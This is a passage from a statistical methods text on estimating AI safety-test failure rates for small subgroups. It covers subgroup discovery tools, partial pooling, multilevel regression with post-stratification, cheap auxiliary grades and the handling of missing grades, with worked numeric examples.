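The measured failure rate falls from 15% to 2.5% because the labeller wrongly puts a fifth of the other 1,960 prompts in the group, which is nearly ten times as many prompts as the group actually contains. The same labeller would distort the failure rate of a common group much less. If half the test cases failed at 15% and half at 1.4%, the measured rates for the labelled halves would be 12.3% and 4.1%.

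For a rare group, wrongly including other prompts distorts the measured failure rate far more than missing members does. If the labeller wrongly included only 1% of the other prompts but still missed 20% of the group, the measured failure rate would be about 10%. A labeller's overall accuracy is therefore not much use without its rate of wrong inclusions.

Labelling errors that depend on the outcome can create a subgroup that doesn't exist. Suppose a topic covers 200 of the 2,000 prompts, with 4 failures, and the other 1,800 prompts have 30. The failure rates are nearly equal, at 2.0% and 1.7%. Now suppose the labeller also reads the responses, and wrongly assigns the topic to 6 of those 30 failed prompts because their responses were harmful. The topic then has 10 failures in 206 cases, or 4.9%, compared with 1.3% elsewhere, even though the labeller got 99.7% of cases right. To prevent this,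 the labeller should see only the prompt, never the response or the grade.

### Searches that allow overlapping groups

A tree puts every case in exactly one leaf. But a prompt can be long, medical and written in Hindi, and the assistant may have separate problems with long prompts and with medical ones. Other searches score each rule on its own, so their groups can overlap. Adding up the failures in overlapping groups can count some failures more than once. In the example, the non-English prompts have 10 failures and the long prompts have 16, but together they have 20, because 6 failures belong to both.

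*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents an interactive tool for this kind of search. By default, the tool picks 100 cases at random and considers only rules that at least one of them satisfies. This avoids checking every combination, and a real group of reasonable size will probably contain at least one of the sampled cases. For each sampled case, the tool scores all the one-feature rules, keeps the best 50 and tries adding a second feature to each, then a third. It discards rules that cover less than 1% of the data.

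The method was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful prompts with two responses each. The words were sorted into 5,000 clusters, and each prompt's features were the clusters that appeared in it. A search of 75,000 cases took about six seconds. Among prompts with words from both an "enforcement, personnel" cluster and a "law, laws" cluster, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. The rate was 80% for the enforcement words alone and 52% for the law words alone, so the law words added little to the rule.

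One of Divisi's scores measures this by dividing a rule's failure rate by the highest rate among the simpler rules it contains. Here the result is 1.05. For long non-English prompts it is 15% divided by 5%, or 3, so the combination matters. The 84% can't be applied to ordinary use, because language models wrote the prompts to fit categories of harm.

Sivaraman and colleagues also watched 13 data scientists use Divisi on an airline passenger survey. All of them quickly found groups of dissatisfied customers, and some of the results surprised them. Four had expected flight delays or similar complaints to matter more than they did. But five wondered whether features were appearing in the rules by chance or through spurious correlations. Divisi reduces the risk of chance findings by measuring the groups on different cases from those it searched, but it had no tool for checking whether one feature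 was standing in for another. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people find more real problems with Divisi than without it.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches exhaustively instead. For each rule, it calculates the best score that any longer version could reach, and skips all the longer versions if that score is too low to make the list. It measures performance by AUC, so it suits filters that give scores rather than pass-or-fail grades.

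A simple search for the worst groups worked badly in their tests. When they ranked groups by AUC alone, with a minimum size of 20, the five worst groups on each of the five datasets in their main comparison averaged 22 to 29 cases. Only one of those 25 groups passed a significance test on separate data. The full method favours larger groups with a balanced mix of outcomes. It also subtracts the best score of any simpler rule from each group's score, to limit near-copies in the list. On the largest dataset, its top groups averaged 6,753 cases, and 99 of 100 candidates passed the test. On the smallest, which had 690 cases in total, none passed.

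In another test, they reversed a model's scores for 54 people who all matched one rule. The full method ranked this group first when it used the ordinary AUC, but missed it with two other performance measures. Someone who has only the list from one measure can't tell which problems a different measure would have revealed.

### Subset scanning

Divisi and SubROC build rules from single values or ranges, such as "Yoruba and long". Zhang and Neill (2016) developed *Bias Scan* for risk predictions in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. It allows any set of values for each feature, such as "Yoruba, Hausa or Zulu, and long", so it can combine weak signals that a tree might separate. This also creates many more groups to search, since four features with five values each allow almost a million.

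The scan compares each outcome yᵢ with a predicted probability pᵢ. It supposes that the odds of failure in a group S are q times the predicted odds, and scores the group by how much better the best q explains the outcomes:

F(S) = max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ].

Both sums run over the cases in S. In the example, the prediction for every case is the test average of 1.7%. The long non-English prompts then score 8.1, with q at about 10, compared with 4.3 for all non-English prompts and 3.7 for all long prompts. The scan can therefore pick the small group directly, without first splitting on language or length.

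To avoid checking every group, the scan chooses values for one feature at a time. It holds the other features fixed, finds the set of values that gives the highest score, then moves to the next feature, and it stops when no change raises the score. Because of the score's mathematical form, the scan can sort a feature's values and check only a few sets. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) describes a later version that repeats the search from random starting groups, because a single run can stop before it finds the highest-scoring group.

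In simulations, Zhang and Neill spread a prediction error over several related combinations of features. The scan detected it about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for a regression that tested the combinations separately. When the error was in only one combination of two or three features, the regression did better.

Allowing any set of values can also produce odd rules. On data about the COMPAS reoffending score, after correcting for prior offences, the scan found 202 women whose first offence was a misdemeanour and whose risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted reoffending rate was 38%, and their actual rate was 21% (p = 0.035). There is no obvious reason for this group to include scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5.

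Adding features, such as dozens of labels included "just in case", also makes real groups harder to detect. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues derive a threshold that the best group's score should exceed, which rises with the number of distinct feature combinations in the data. With 100 combinations and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 29, far above the 8.1 in the example, though it is cautious and assumes a large sample.

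### Profiling a language model's weaknesses

Some methods for language models create the groups and their descriptions in one process. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each test case requires, without mentioning the case's details.
2. An embedding model converts the descriptions into numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the cases into groups, then divides each group again, down to single cases.
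4. A language model summarises each group's descriptions, working from the smallest groups up.

The method then tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold, and otherwise searches within those subgroups. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues don't correct the tests for the number of groups, so a long list of weaknesses will contain some due to chance.

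The EvalTree paper compares its method with two others that produce a flat list of weaknesses. On both MATH and a set of WildChat conversations, performance was lower on held-out cases that fit EvalTree's weaknesses than on those that fit the other methods' weaknesses. In a second test, on artificial results with ten planted weaknesses, EvalTree's list matched the planted ones better than either other method's best list for most list lengths. One limitation is that a language model decided which held-out cases belonged to each weakness, so its labelling errors affected the comparison.

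EvalTree's most useful result for safety testing came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. In a group about ethical and sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4's apparent weakness came from how voters graded the responses, so it is worth reading some of the cases in a bad subgroup before blaming the model.

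EvalTree forms its groups without using information about which cases failed, so a group can mix cases the model handles well with cases it doesn't. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to choose the groups. At each step, a language model given only the questions and reference answers proposes several ways to divide the cases and sorts the cases by each one. The method keeps the division that best separates high scores from low ones. For a single model, it measures this by variance reduction, as an ordinary regression tree does, with a preference for groups of similar size.

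TIDE and EvalTree were compared by building trees for five models on half of each of four benchmarks and checking them on the other half. TIDE's rankings of weak groups had correlations of 0.70 to 1.00 between the halves, while EvalTree's ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. TIDE's weak groups also scored further below the model's average than EvalTree's in 19 of the 20 comparisons. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen-Plus scored 89.5% overall and about 52% in its weak group. The other three benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety tests.

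Some of TIDE's contrasts between models may be based on very few questions. On contract law, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. These scores match 7 and 8 correct answers out of 9, or 14 and 16 out of 18.

A model can also fail a single prompt for several reasons. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) group the individual criteria that graders apply to each response, so one prompt can appear in many groups. They had another model sort some groups into categories repeatedly, and revised the categories if the groups kept landing in different ones. This check is worth copying for any automatic labeller. They trained four small models on examples aimed at the weaknesses they found. On average, all four did better in finance, and three did better in law, than when trained on examples chosen by EvalTree or at random.

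Gupta and colleagues required each group to have more than 30 criteria. Their finance prompts had about 17 criteria each, so two prompts could in principle meet that minimum. The number of different prompts is a better guide to how much evidence a group contains.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medical imaging has the same difficulty as free text, because a scan doesn't come with a list of the features that matter. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* and a later paper by much the same team, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), used embeddings to divide images into 15 groups. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another. The main task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays.

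Nobody knows the true hidden groups in real X-rays, so the researchers first made some. They added bright vertical lines, a hospital tag, or both to some images, more often when the heart was enlarged, so the model learned to rely on them. The clustering separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about them. This shows only that the method can work for strong, visible features.

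For real images, the 2025 study measured the gap between the best and worst groups, and how far the images in each group shared a known attribute. Most X-ray groups had about 90% accuracy, but some fell below 60%. No group defined by metadata had accuracy that low. In the second task, skin cancer detection, one group of 738 images had 5% accuracy. The X-ray groups matched sex, age and ethnicity poorly. The skin groups matched lesion colour and size well, but breaking the results down by colour or size alone didn't reveal the same gaps.

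Bissoto and colleagues went further and compared each X-ray group with the other images on every recorded attribute.

| Measure | Range across discovered groups | Range across metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity (share of enlarged hearts detected) | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

These ranges overstate the advantage of discovery. The clustering used the heart model's predictions as well as the embeddings, so it could group images because the model had classified them as positive. In the worst group, the model classified nearly all the images as positive, which guarantees high sensitivity and many false alarms. Grouping images with similar scores also tends to lower the AUC, and the worst group was the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be clustering prompts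 partly by how the assistant responded.

The metadata explained some groups, such as side-view images or men with a high body mass index, but not others. One group had no strong link to any attribute. Two groups with similar profiles differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy, and another pair differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The worst group's scores were still inflated after the researchers accounted for every recorded factor. They suggest sending such cases to a specialist even when nobody can explain the group.

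The choice of embedding model also affected the explanations. An embedding model trained on ordinary images produced no groups linked to lung disease, while one trained on medical images produced four, with similar gaps in performance. A clustering is therefore one of several possible descriptions of where the evaluated model fails.

### Measuring a group's share of real use

To weight a discovered group, a company must know the group's share of real use, so it has to find the same group in a sample of traffic. It can apply rules based on metadata or words directly to the traffic. EvalTree can place a new prompt by describing it, embedding the description and following the nearest cluster at each level. Groups of grading criteria, as in CRAFT, are harder to find in traffic because someone would first have to write criteria for the real requests.

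The same labeller must run on both the test set and the traffic. Suppose people label the test set correctly, but the labeller with the 20% error rate labels the traffic. Long non-English prompts make up 8% of use, but the labeller would put 24.8% of prompts in that group. If the company divided prompts into just this group and all others, and weighted the two by their labelled share of traffic, it would estimate a population failure rate of 4.8% instead of 2.5%.

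Using the faulty labeller on both the test and the traffic removes the mismatch but not the errors. The labeller would put 21.2% of the test and 24.8% of the traffic in the group, so each case in the group would get a weight of 1.17 instead of 4. The estimate would be 1.73%, almost the same as the unweighted average. Selection is no longer ignorable, because cases with the same label are a different mixture in the test than in real use.

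The company can correct the share if people check a random sample of the traffic labels. If the labeller wrongly includes a fraction f of other requests and misses a fraction m of the group, then

true share = (labelled share − f) / (1 − f − m),

which here gives (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 8%. The error rates should come from real requests, since a labeller may do better on tidy test prompts. The correction also makes the share less precise. With perfect labels, 2,000 requests would give the 8% share to within about 1.2 percentage points. With this labeller the margin would be about 3.2 points, even if the company knew its error rates exactly.

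## How can a failure rate be estimated for a subgroup with few test cases?

Weighting gives a small subgroup its proper share of the total, but it doesn't make the estimate of that subgroup's failure rate more precise. In the invented example, the 15% rate for long prompts in other languages still comes from only 40 cases. *Partial pooling* gives a steadier estimate by pulling each group's rate towards the overall pattern, with a stronger pull on groups that have fewer cases.

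Suppose the company expects a cell to fail about 2% of the time, and gives this expectation as much influence as 25 test cases. Statisticians call such a starting expectation a *prior*. Here it is the distribution Beta(0.5, 24.5), which works like 25 extra cases with half a failure among them. For a cell with y failures in n cases, the pooled rate is

(y + 0.5) / (n + 25).

| Cell | Test cases | Own failure rate | Pooled failure rate |
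|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1,400 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| English, long | 400 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Other languages, short | 160 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Other languages, long | 40 | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Only the smallest cell's estimate changes much, because its 40 real cases make up just 62% of the 65 real and imaginary cases combined. This change accounts for almost all of the fall in the population estimate from 2.75% to about 2.3%. Pooling also gives more believable estimates for cells without failures, such as 1.7% instead of 0% for a cell with five cases.

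The estimate depends heavily on the strength of the prior. The smallest cell's estimated rate would be 12.4% with a prior worth 10 cases and 5.7% with one worth 100. With dozens of cells, an evaluator can estimate the strength from how much the cells differ, but four cells provide very little information about it. Even with more cells, treating the estimated strength as exact is risky. When Kim (2026) did this in a simulation for *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, the 95% intervals in one scenario contained the true value only 26% of the time. Kim switched to a method that allows for uncertainty about the strength.

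### Sensible caution or a hidden hazard?

Pooling usually reduces the average error across many subgroups, but it can increase the error for a subgroup whose failure rate is unusual. The table shows the results expected from repeated tests of 40 cases at different true failure rates. The typical error includes both bias and random variation.

| True failure rate | Average pooled estimate | Typical error without pooling | Typical error with pooling |
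|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 5% | 3.8% | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 6.9% | 4.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 15% | 10.0% | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 25% | 16.2% | 6.8 points | 9.8 points |

Pooling improves the estimate for a cell with a fairly typical failure rate, but makes it worse once the cell's true rate is above about 13%. For cells with high rates, the pooled estimate is too low on average, which is dangerous because those cells are the most important to find in a safety evaluation.

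This caution is sensible when the company has no reason to expect the cell to be different, especially if it noticed the cell only because its rate was the highest among many. But the prior above gives a cell only about a 1 in 200 chance of a true rate over 15%. That is hard to justify for long prompts in other languages, given the evidence that safety training often works less well in languages with little training data. The test results also fit an ordinary rate badly, since a true rate of 2% would produce six or more failures in 40 cases only about 1 time in 7,000.

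The company should therefore report both figures, with the number of cases and the prior. If its limit for any group is 5%, both 10% and 15% are too high, so the choice of method doesn't matter. If the limit is 12%, the assistant passes with pooling and fails without it, and readers should know that the conclusion depends on an assumption. The company should also report the intervals, because the pooled one is narrower, at about 4% to 18% compared with 7% to 29% for the 40 cases alone.

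### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Pulling every cell towards the same 2% ignores what the company knows about the cells. Long prompts fail more often than short ones in English, and short prompts fail more often in other languages than in English, so a long prompt in another language probably has a rate above 2%. *Multilevel regression and post-stratification* (MRP), a standard method for estimating opinion in small regions from national polls, uses this information in four steps:

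1. Fit a model of the failure rate. For cell c, it could be logit(p_c) = α + a_language + b_length + d_language,length, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The model treats the effects of different languages as draws from one distribution and estimates its spread from the data. The less the languages seem to differ, the more strongly it pulls their effects together. It does the same for the other effects.
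2. Use the model to predict a failure rate y_c for every cell, including those with no test cases.
3. Find each cell's share of the target population, π_c.
4. Add up the predictions multiplied by the shares: θ = Σ π_c y_c.

The last two steps are ordinary post-stratification, except that each cell's rate comes from a model fitted to all the cases instead of from the cell's own cases alone.

The example has too few languages and lengths to estimate how much their effects vary, but a simpler calculation shows how the model uses data from other subgroups. An ordinary logistic regression without the term d assumes that length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every language. It predicts a failure rate of 10.9% for long prompts in other languages, and the population estimate is 2.7%. A multilevel model that included d would usually give the small cell a rate between 10.9% and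 15%.

A goodness-of-fit test can help check whether it is reasonable to leave out d. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses such tests to investigate which features drive the differences between groups. In the example, the test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with the model without d. But with only six failures in the cell, the test could easily miss a real interaction.

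MRP's biggest advantage over plain post-stratification is that it can make predictions for empty cells, but those are also its least reliable predictions. If the company had no long prompts in other languages, the simpler model would combine the effects of language and length and predict a failure rate of 6.1% for them. This is less than half of the 15% in the actual test, and the data in the other three cells would not reveal the error. Plain post-stratification would at least make the gap obvious, because it would produce no estimate for that cell.

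MRP also needs the population share of every combination of features. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) shows how to calculate the range of possible estimates when only the separate total for each feature is known. In the example, if the company knew only that 30% of requests were in other languages and 28% were long, long prompts in other languages could make up between 0% and 28% of use. The simpler model's predictions would then give a population failure rate between 2.2% and 3.7%. This range doesn't include chance error in the predictions. Marbach also warns that leaving out a feature because its population shares are unavailable can make the estimates wrong, however large the sample is.

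### How well does the regression step work?

Kim tested the regression step on a Korean survey of media use. Kim divided the survey's 8,675 respondents into 14 groups by sex and age, and treated the share of each group that used a service such as YouTube as the true rate. Kim then drew 200 samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 800 people and compared ways of estimating those rates. The multilevel model was more accurate than simple group averages at every size. According to a curve fitted to the results, it was about as accurate with 100 people as group averages would be with 384.

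When Kim removed one group from the sample and predicted its rate from the others, the model's average error was 11.1 points with 50 people and 4.6 with 800. Pooling towards a single average, without using sex or age, gave errors of 14.2 and 12.6 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from using sex and age to identify similar groups.

The model's intervals were too narrow, though. With 50 people, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 86% of the time, and with 800 people only 82%. As the sample grew, the intervals shrank but the errors from the model's assumptions remained. With 100 people, the intervals contained 68% of the true rates in the quarter closest to 0% or 100%. Kim did not establish the cause, but most safety failure rates are close to 0%, so the result is a reason to distrust narrow intervals from such models. The model was also accurate on average but made large errors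 for individual groups. Even with 800 people, its worst error was typically about 20 percentage points.

An evaluator may have outside information about a cell with no test cases, such as a cheap grader's results. Kim tried something similar with survey answers written by language models. Using those answers as a separate prior for each group did not help with groups that had no real answers, because their estimates stayed at the prior. Adding the answers as a predictor inside the multilevel model reduced the average error in a sample of 50 people from 11.1 points to 10.3 or 8.3, depending on which language model wrote them. Kim added that analysis after the planned comparisons, so it needs confirming.

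### Replacing the regression with trees

The analyst has to specify each interaction in the regression, but tree models can learn interactions from the data. A common choice is *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), which adds up the predictions of many small trees and uses priors to keep each tree's contribution small. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) describes a version in which BART predicts the outcome for every cell, including empty ones, before the usual post-stratification.

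BART can also use a prompt's exact length instead of sorting prompts into "short" and "long". In simulations with few features, *Inference from Non-Random Samples Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (2021) found that BART and a related method outperformed post-stratification and raking, partly because they made better use of continuous features. Both methods also worked with many features, provided selection had not left too few cases at the extremes. So BART might handle prompts of typical length well but give poor estimates for very long ones if the test had hardly any.

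Trees don't solve the problem of empty cells. If the example had no long prompts in other languages, a single tree would put them in a leaf with one of their neighbours and predict 2.5%, even further from 15% than the logistic regression's 6.1%. BART can combine the effects of language and length across its trees, but there is no data to check whether they combine the same way in the missing cell.

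### Differences between groups of users

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 language models using a multilevel statistical model with census weighting. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds paid study participants and employs the researchers. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and said which was better, or that they were tied.

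The statistical model gives each language model a general skill score plus an adjustment for each demographic group. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. The overall score weights each adjustment by that group's share of the census population.

Rankings varied most by age. A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. The models are now old, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on who does the rating.

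HUMAINE measures what people prefer, which is a poor guide to how often a model fails a safety test. One of its questions was about "trust, ethics and safety", but 65% of those comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models were similarly safe or ordinary conversations rarely gave people a reason to judge safety. Two models that answer a cooking question harmlessly may behave very differently when someone asks for help with a crime.

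The statistical model also only adds together the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. If older Hispanic users disliked a language model for reasons that didn't apply to older people or Hispanic people in general, the statistical model would spread the effect across those two larger groups. Census weighting can't correct for other ways in which people who sign up for paid studies differ from the public.

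### Differences between graders

A group's failure rate also depends on who judges the responses. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed safety ratings from DICES, a 2023 dataset. The ratings came from 252 people, who judged 1,340 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation.

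In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Among American raters, 36% of 25 White people and 70% of 23 Black people called the conversation unsafe. Under a majority vote, a panel split evenly between the two groups would be expected to fail the response, with 53% calling it unsafe, while a panel that was 90% White and 10% Black would be expected to pass it, with 39% calling it unsafe.

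Homan and colleagues used multilevel models with separate effects for each rater and each conversation, so that one strict person's many ratings didn't count as independent evidence about a whole demographic group. Ethnicity and gender had few clear effects separately, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate a conversation "safe", while East Asian women were less likely than White raters to rate one "unsafe". The result for age is unclear because the paper's text reports fewer "safe" ratings from older people, but a figure caption reports fewer "unsafe" ones.

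This evidence is limited because including combinations of demographic features improved the model's predictions only slightly, and the share of variation it explained stayed at 60%. Some groups were also tiny. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and a multilevel model can't be used to determine whether ten people are typical of their group, even if they produce thousands of ratings.

Later studies examine more closely how the effect of a rater's background depends on the content. *PluriHarms* (2026), which covers judgments of harmful prompts, found that models fitted the ratings best when they included rater traits, prompt features and interactions between the two. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, to themselves and to others. One of the datasets in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reduces the need for pooling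 because it has nearly equal numbers of raters for every combination of ethnicity, age and gender.

### Sharpening an estimate with cheap grades

Partial pooling uses information from other groups. An evaluator can instead learn more about the small group itself by having a language model grade many more responses from that group. These grades are cheap but may be biased. *Local Augmented Control-Variate Evaluation* (LACE), the method in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, uses them to improve a trusted estimate without assuming they are correct.

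For group z, let T be all the responses with a cheap grade and L the random subset that also has a trusted grade. The estimate is

θ(z) = Y_L(z) − β(z) × [S_L(z) − S_T(z)],

where Y_L is the failure rate in the trusted grades, S_L and S_T are the average cheap grades in the two sets, and β says how strongly to correct. With several cheap signals, S and β become lists of numbers.

Suppose the company has 400 responses to long prompts in other languages and people grade a random 40 of them, finding six failures. A language model flags eight of the 40, or 20%, but only 14% of all 400. The 40 therefore happened to include too many responses that look bad, and the 15% is probably too high. If five of the six failures were among the eight flagged responses, β is about 0.59, and the estimate becomes

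15% − 0.59 × (20% − 14%) = 11.4%.

The correction compares the cheap grader's average on L with its average on T. If the grader wrongly flagged an extra 10% of responses in both sets, the difference would still be 6 points. LACE calls this *centring*. Because L is a random subset of T, the two averages are equal in expectation, so the correction is zero on average for any fixed β. A bad choice of β makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In practice, the evaluator estimates β from the same trusted grades, which can introduce a small bias.

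The gain in efficiency over using the trusted grades alone is

1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²),

where π is the share of responses with trusted grades and R² is the share of variation in those grades that the cheap ones explain within the group. In the example, π is 0.1 and R² is about 0.44, so the gain is about 1.7 and the 40 trusted grades are worth about 66. Even perfect cheap grades couldn't raise the gain above 1/π, or 10.

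The paper's experiments found larger gains, from 2.7 to 11 times with an average of 5.5, across eight benchmarks, three models and three numbers of trusted grades. They measured correct answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and science, so they aren't direct evidence about safety. There are also reasons to expect less in practice:

- LACE combined six cheap signals, including comparisons with other models' answers. With only the main judge's score, the average gain was 1.05, and with 50 trusted grades the estimates were worse than without it.
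- Claude Opus 4.6 judged much weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3. A judge may be less helpful when it is no better than the model it grades.
- The experiments measured how closely LACE estimated performance on each set of 500 questions, not on the wider population of similar questions. The 1/π limit applies only to the wider population. With 200 trusted grades it would be 2.5, but the average gain in the experiments was 5.4.

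A small group also gives little information for choosing β. Estimating six coefficients from 40 cases with six failures would be very unreliable. LACE therefore shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which makes them more stable but doesn't make up for the lack of data.

LACE requires the trusted grades to come from a random subset. If people graded only the responses the machine grader had flagged, the two averages would differ because of how the company chose the responses, and the correction would be unreliable. Kawano and colleagues make the same point about a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*. Machine grades can't correct for a sample in which failures were more likely to reach a human grader.

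Evaluators can also combine outside information with partial pooling. Kawano and colleagues estimated a small model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions of each type. Estimates based only on each task's own questions had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling them towards a common average barely reduced it. Adding earlier models' success rates on the same questions and pooling related tasks more strongly reduced the error to 5.9 points. For a safety test, the equivalent information would be how often earlier models failed on the same prompts.

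The earlier models' results also help when failures are rare. If each group's starting estimate came only from its own grades, a group without failures would have an estimated variance of zero, and the method wouldn't pool it at all.

### Collecting more cases

All of these methods need assumptions or extra data, and it may be simpler to test more prompts from the small group. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

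n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent cases. For a rate of 15% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or 196 cases. The company already has 40, so it needs 156 more. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,225 cases in total.

The calculation requires a guess at the failure rate. If the true rate were 29%, the top of the current interval, the company would need 317 cases. The safest choice is 385 cases, which is enough whatever the true rate is.

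The new cases must be different prompts that resemble real requests. If the company ran each prompt five times and outcomes for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 588 runs, or 118 prompts, to match the precision of 196 different prompts run once each. Long prompts in other languages make up 8% of use, so a random sample would need about 2,450 requests to include 196 of them. If the company can sort its traffic by language and length, it can sample from this group directly.

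If the group had 196 cases instead of 40 and the same 15% failure rate, the standard error of the population estimate would fall from 0.57 to 0.40 percentage points. The prior would also matter much less. Pooling would lower the group's estimated rate to 13.5%, compared with 10% when it had 40 cases.

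## What should be done about missing grades and missing descriptions?

Suppose the company in the invented example actually ran 60 long prompts in other languages, but the table includes only the 40 that were graded, 6 of which failed. If none of the 20 ungraded cases failed, the cell's failure rate is 6 / 60, or 10%. If all of them failed, it is 26 / 60, or 43%. With the other three cells unchanged, the failure rate in real use is somewhere between 2.35% and 5.0%.

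A case's outcome is missing when it has no grade, which happens if the reply times out, a grader can't make sense of it, or no grader reads the language. A case can also lack a feature, such as the user's age, region or intent. An ungraded case gives no direct evidence about failure, but a graded case with an unknown age still counts towards the overall failure rate, and only its subgroup is uncertain.

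### Three kinds of missingness

Let R = 1 if a case has a grade, x be its recorded features and y its true outcome. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- Grades are *missing completely at random* if P(R = 1 | x, y) is the same for every case. A crash that wipes out a random tenth of the grades is an example.
- Grades are *missing at random* if P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x). If only one grader reads Yoruba, many Yoruba responses will have no grade, but Yoruba failures are no more likely to lack one than Yoruba passes. This is the condition for ignorable selection, applied to grades.
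- Grades are *missing not at random* if failures are more or less likely to lack a grade even among cases with the same recorded features. This happens when graders skip disturbing responses, or when a judge model declines to read them.

Missing data is easy to misclassify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as causes of empty responses that are missing completely at random. That may be reasonable in a test of knowledge, but in a safety test a refusal is often the correct response. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and fails on 10 of the other 40. If the software records refusals as missing and drops them, the measured failure rate rises from 10% to 25%.

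Missing grades are common when language models do the grading. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs had no label because the model checking them had failed. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, 7% of 84,088 answers couldn't be read as yes or no. For two models that tended to give long, conditional answers, the shares were 28% and 22%.

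These gaps are often systematic. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) notes that models are more likely to fail or time out on long, unstructured or complex answers, and recommends reporting how many cases the grader completed. Long prompts in other languages could easily produce such answers.

Graders sometimes mark an item as ungradable by mistake. In a test in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge model answered "not applicable" 16 times, and 10 of those answers were wrong. One of the software's settings leaves such answers out of the score's denominator, so the errors change the score without being visible in it.

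The easiest remedy is to have people grade some of the missing cases. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) did this with a sample of 120 responses. An automatic labeller had marked 11 as unclassifiable, but people could grade eight of those and found four unfair. Of the 108 responses that both the labeller and people could classify, 87 were unfair. Dropping the unclassifiable responses would have slightly overstated the share of unfair responses in this sample, but eight cases are too few to judge the labeller in general.

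### Dropping, weighting, imputing or bounding

In the earlier case, 30 of the 40 graded responses are in French and 10 are in Yoruba, with three failures in each language, and the two languages are equally common in this cell in real use. If all 20 ungraded responses are in Yoruba, the company ran 30 prompts in each language.

| Method | What it assumes about the 20 ungraded responses | Failure rate in the cell | Failure rate in real use |
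|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | They fail as often as the 40 graded ones | 15% | 2.75% |
| Weight the graded responses by language | They fail as often as graded Yoruba responses | 20% | 3.15% |
| Impute grades by language | They fail as often as graded Yoruba responses | 20% | 3.15% |
| Calculate bounds | Nothing | 10% to 43% | 2.35% to 5.0% |

*Response weighting* works like weighting by the chance of selection, but uses the estimated chance that a case has a grade. All the French responses are graded and a third of the Yoruba responses are, so their weights are 1 and 3, and the failure rate is (3 + 9) / 60, or 20%.

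*Imputation* fills in the missing grades with predictions. Three of the 10 graded Yoruba responses failed, so each ungraded one gets a value of 0.3. These values add six failures to the six observed, so the estimated failure rate is again 12 / 60, or 20%. The two methods agree exactly because both use language alone to define similar cases.

Both methods are only as good as the features they use. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) notes that survey designers usually weight responses as if nonrespondents were missing completely at random, which is implausible when participation is voluntary.

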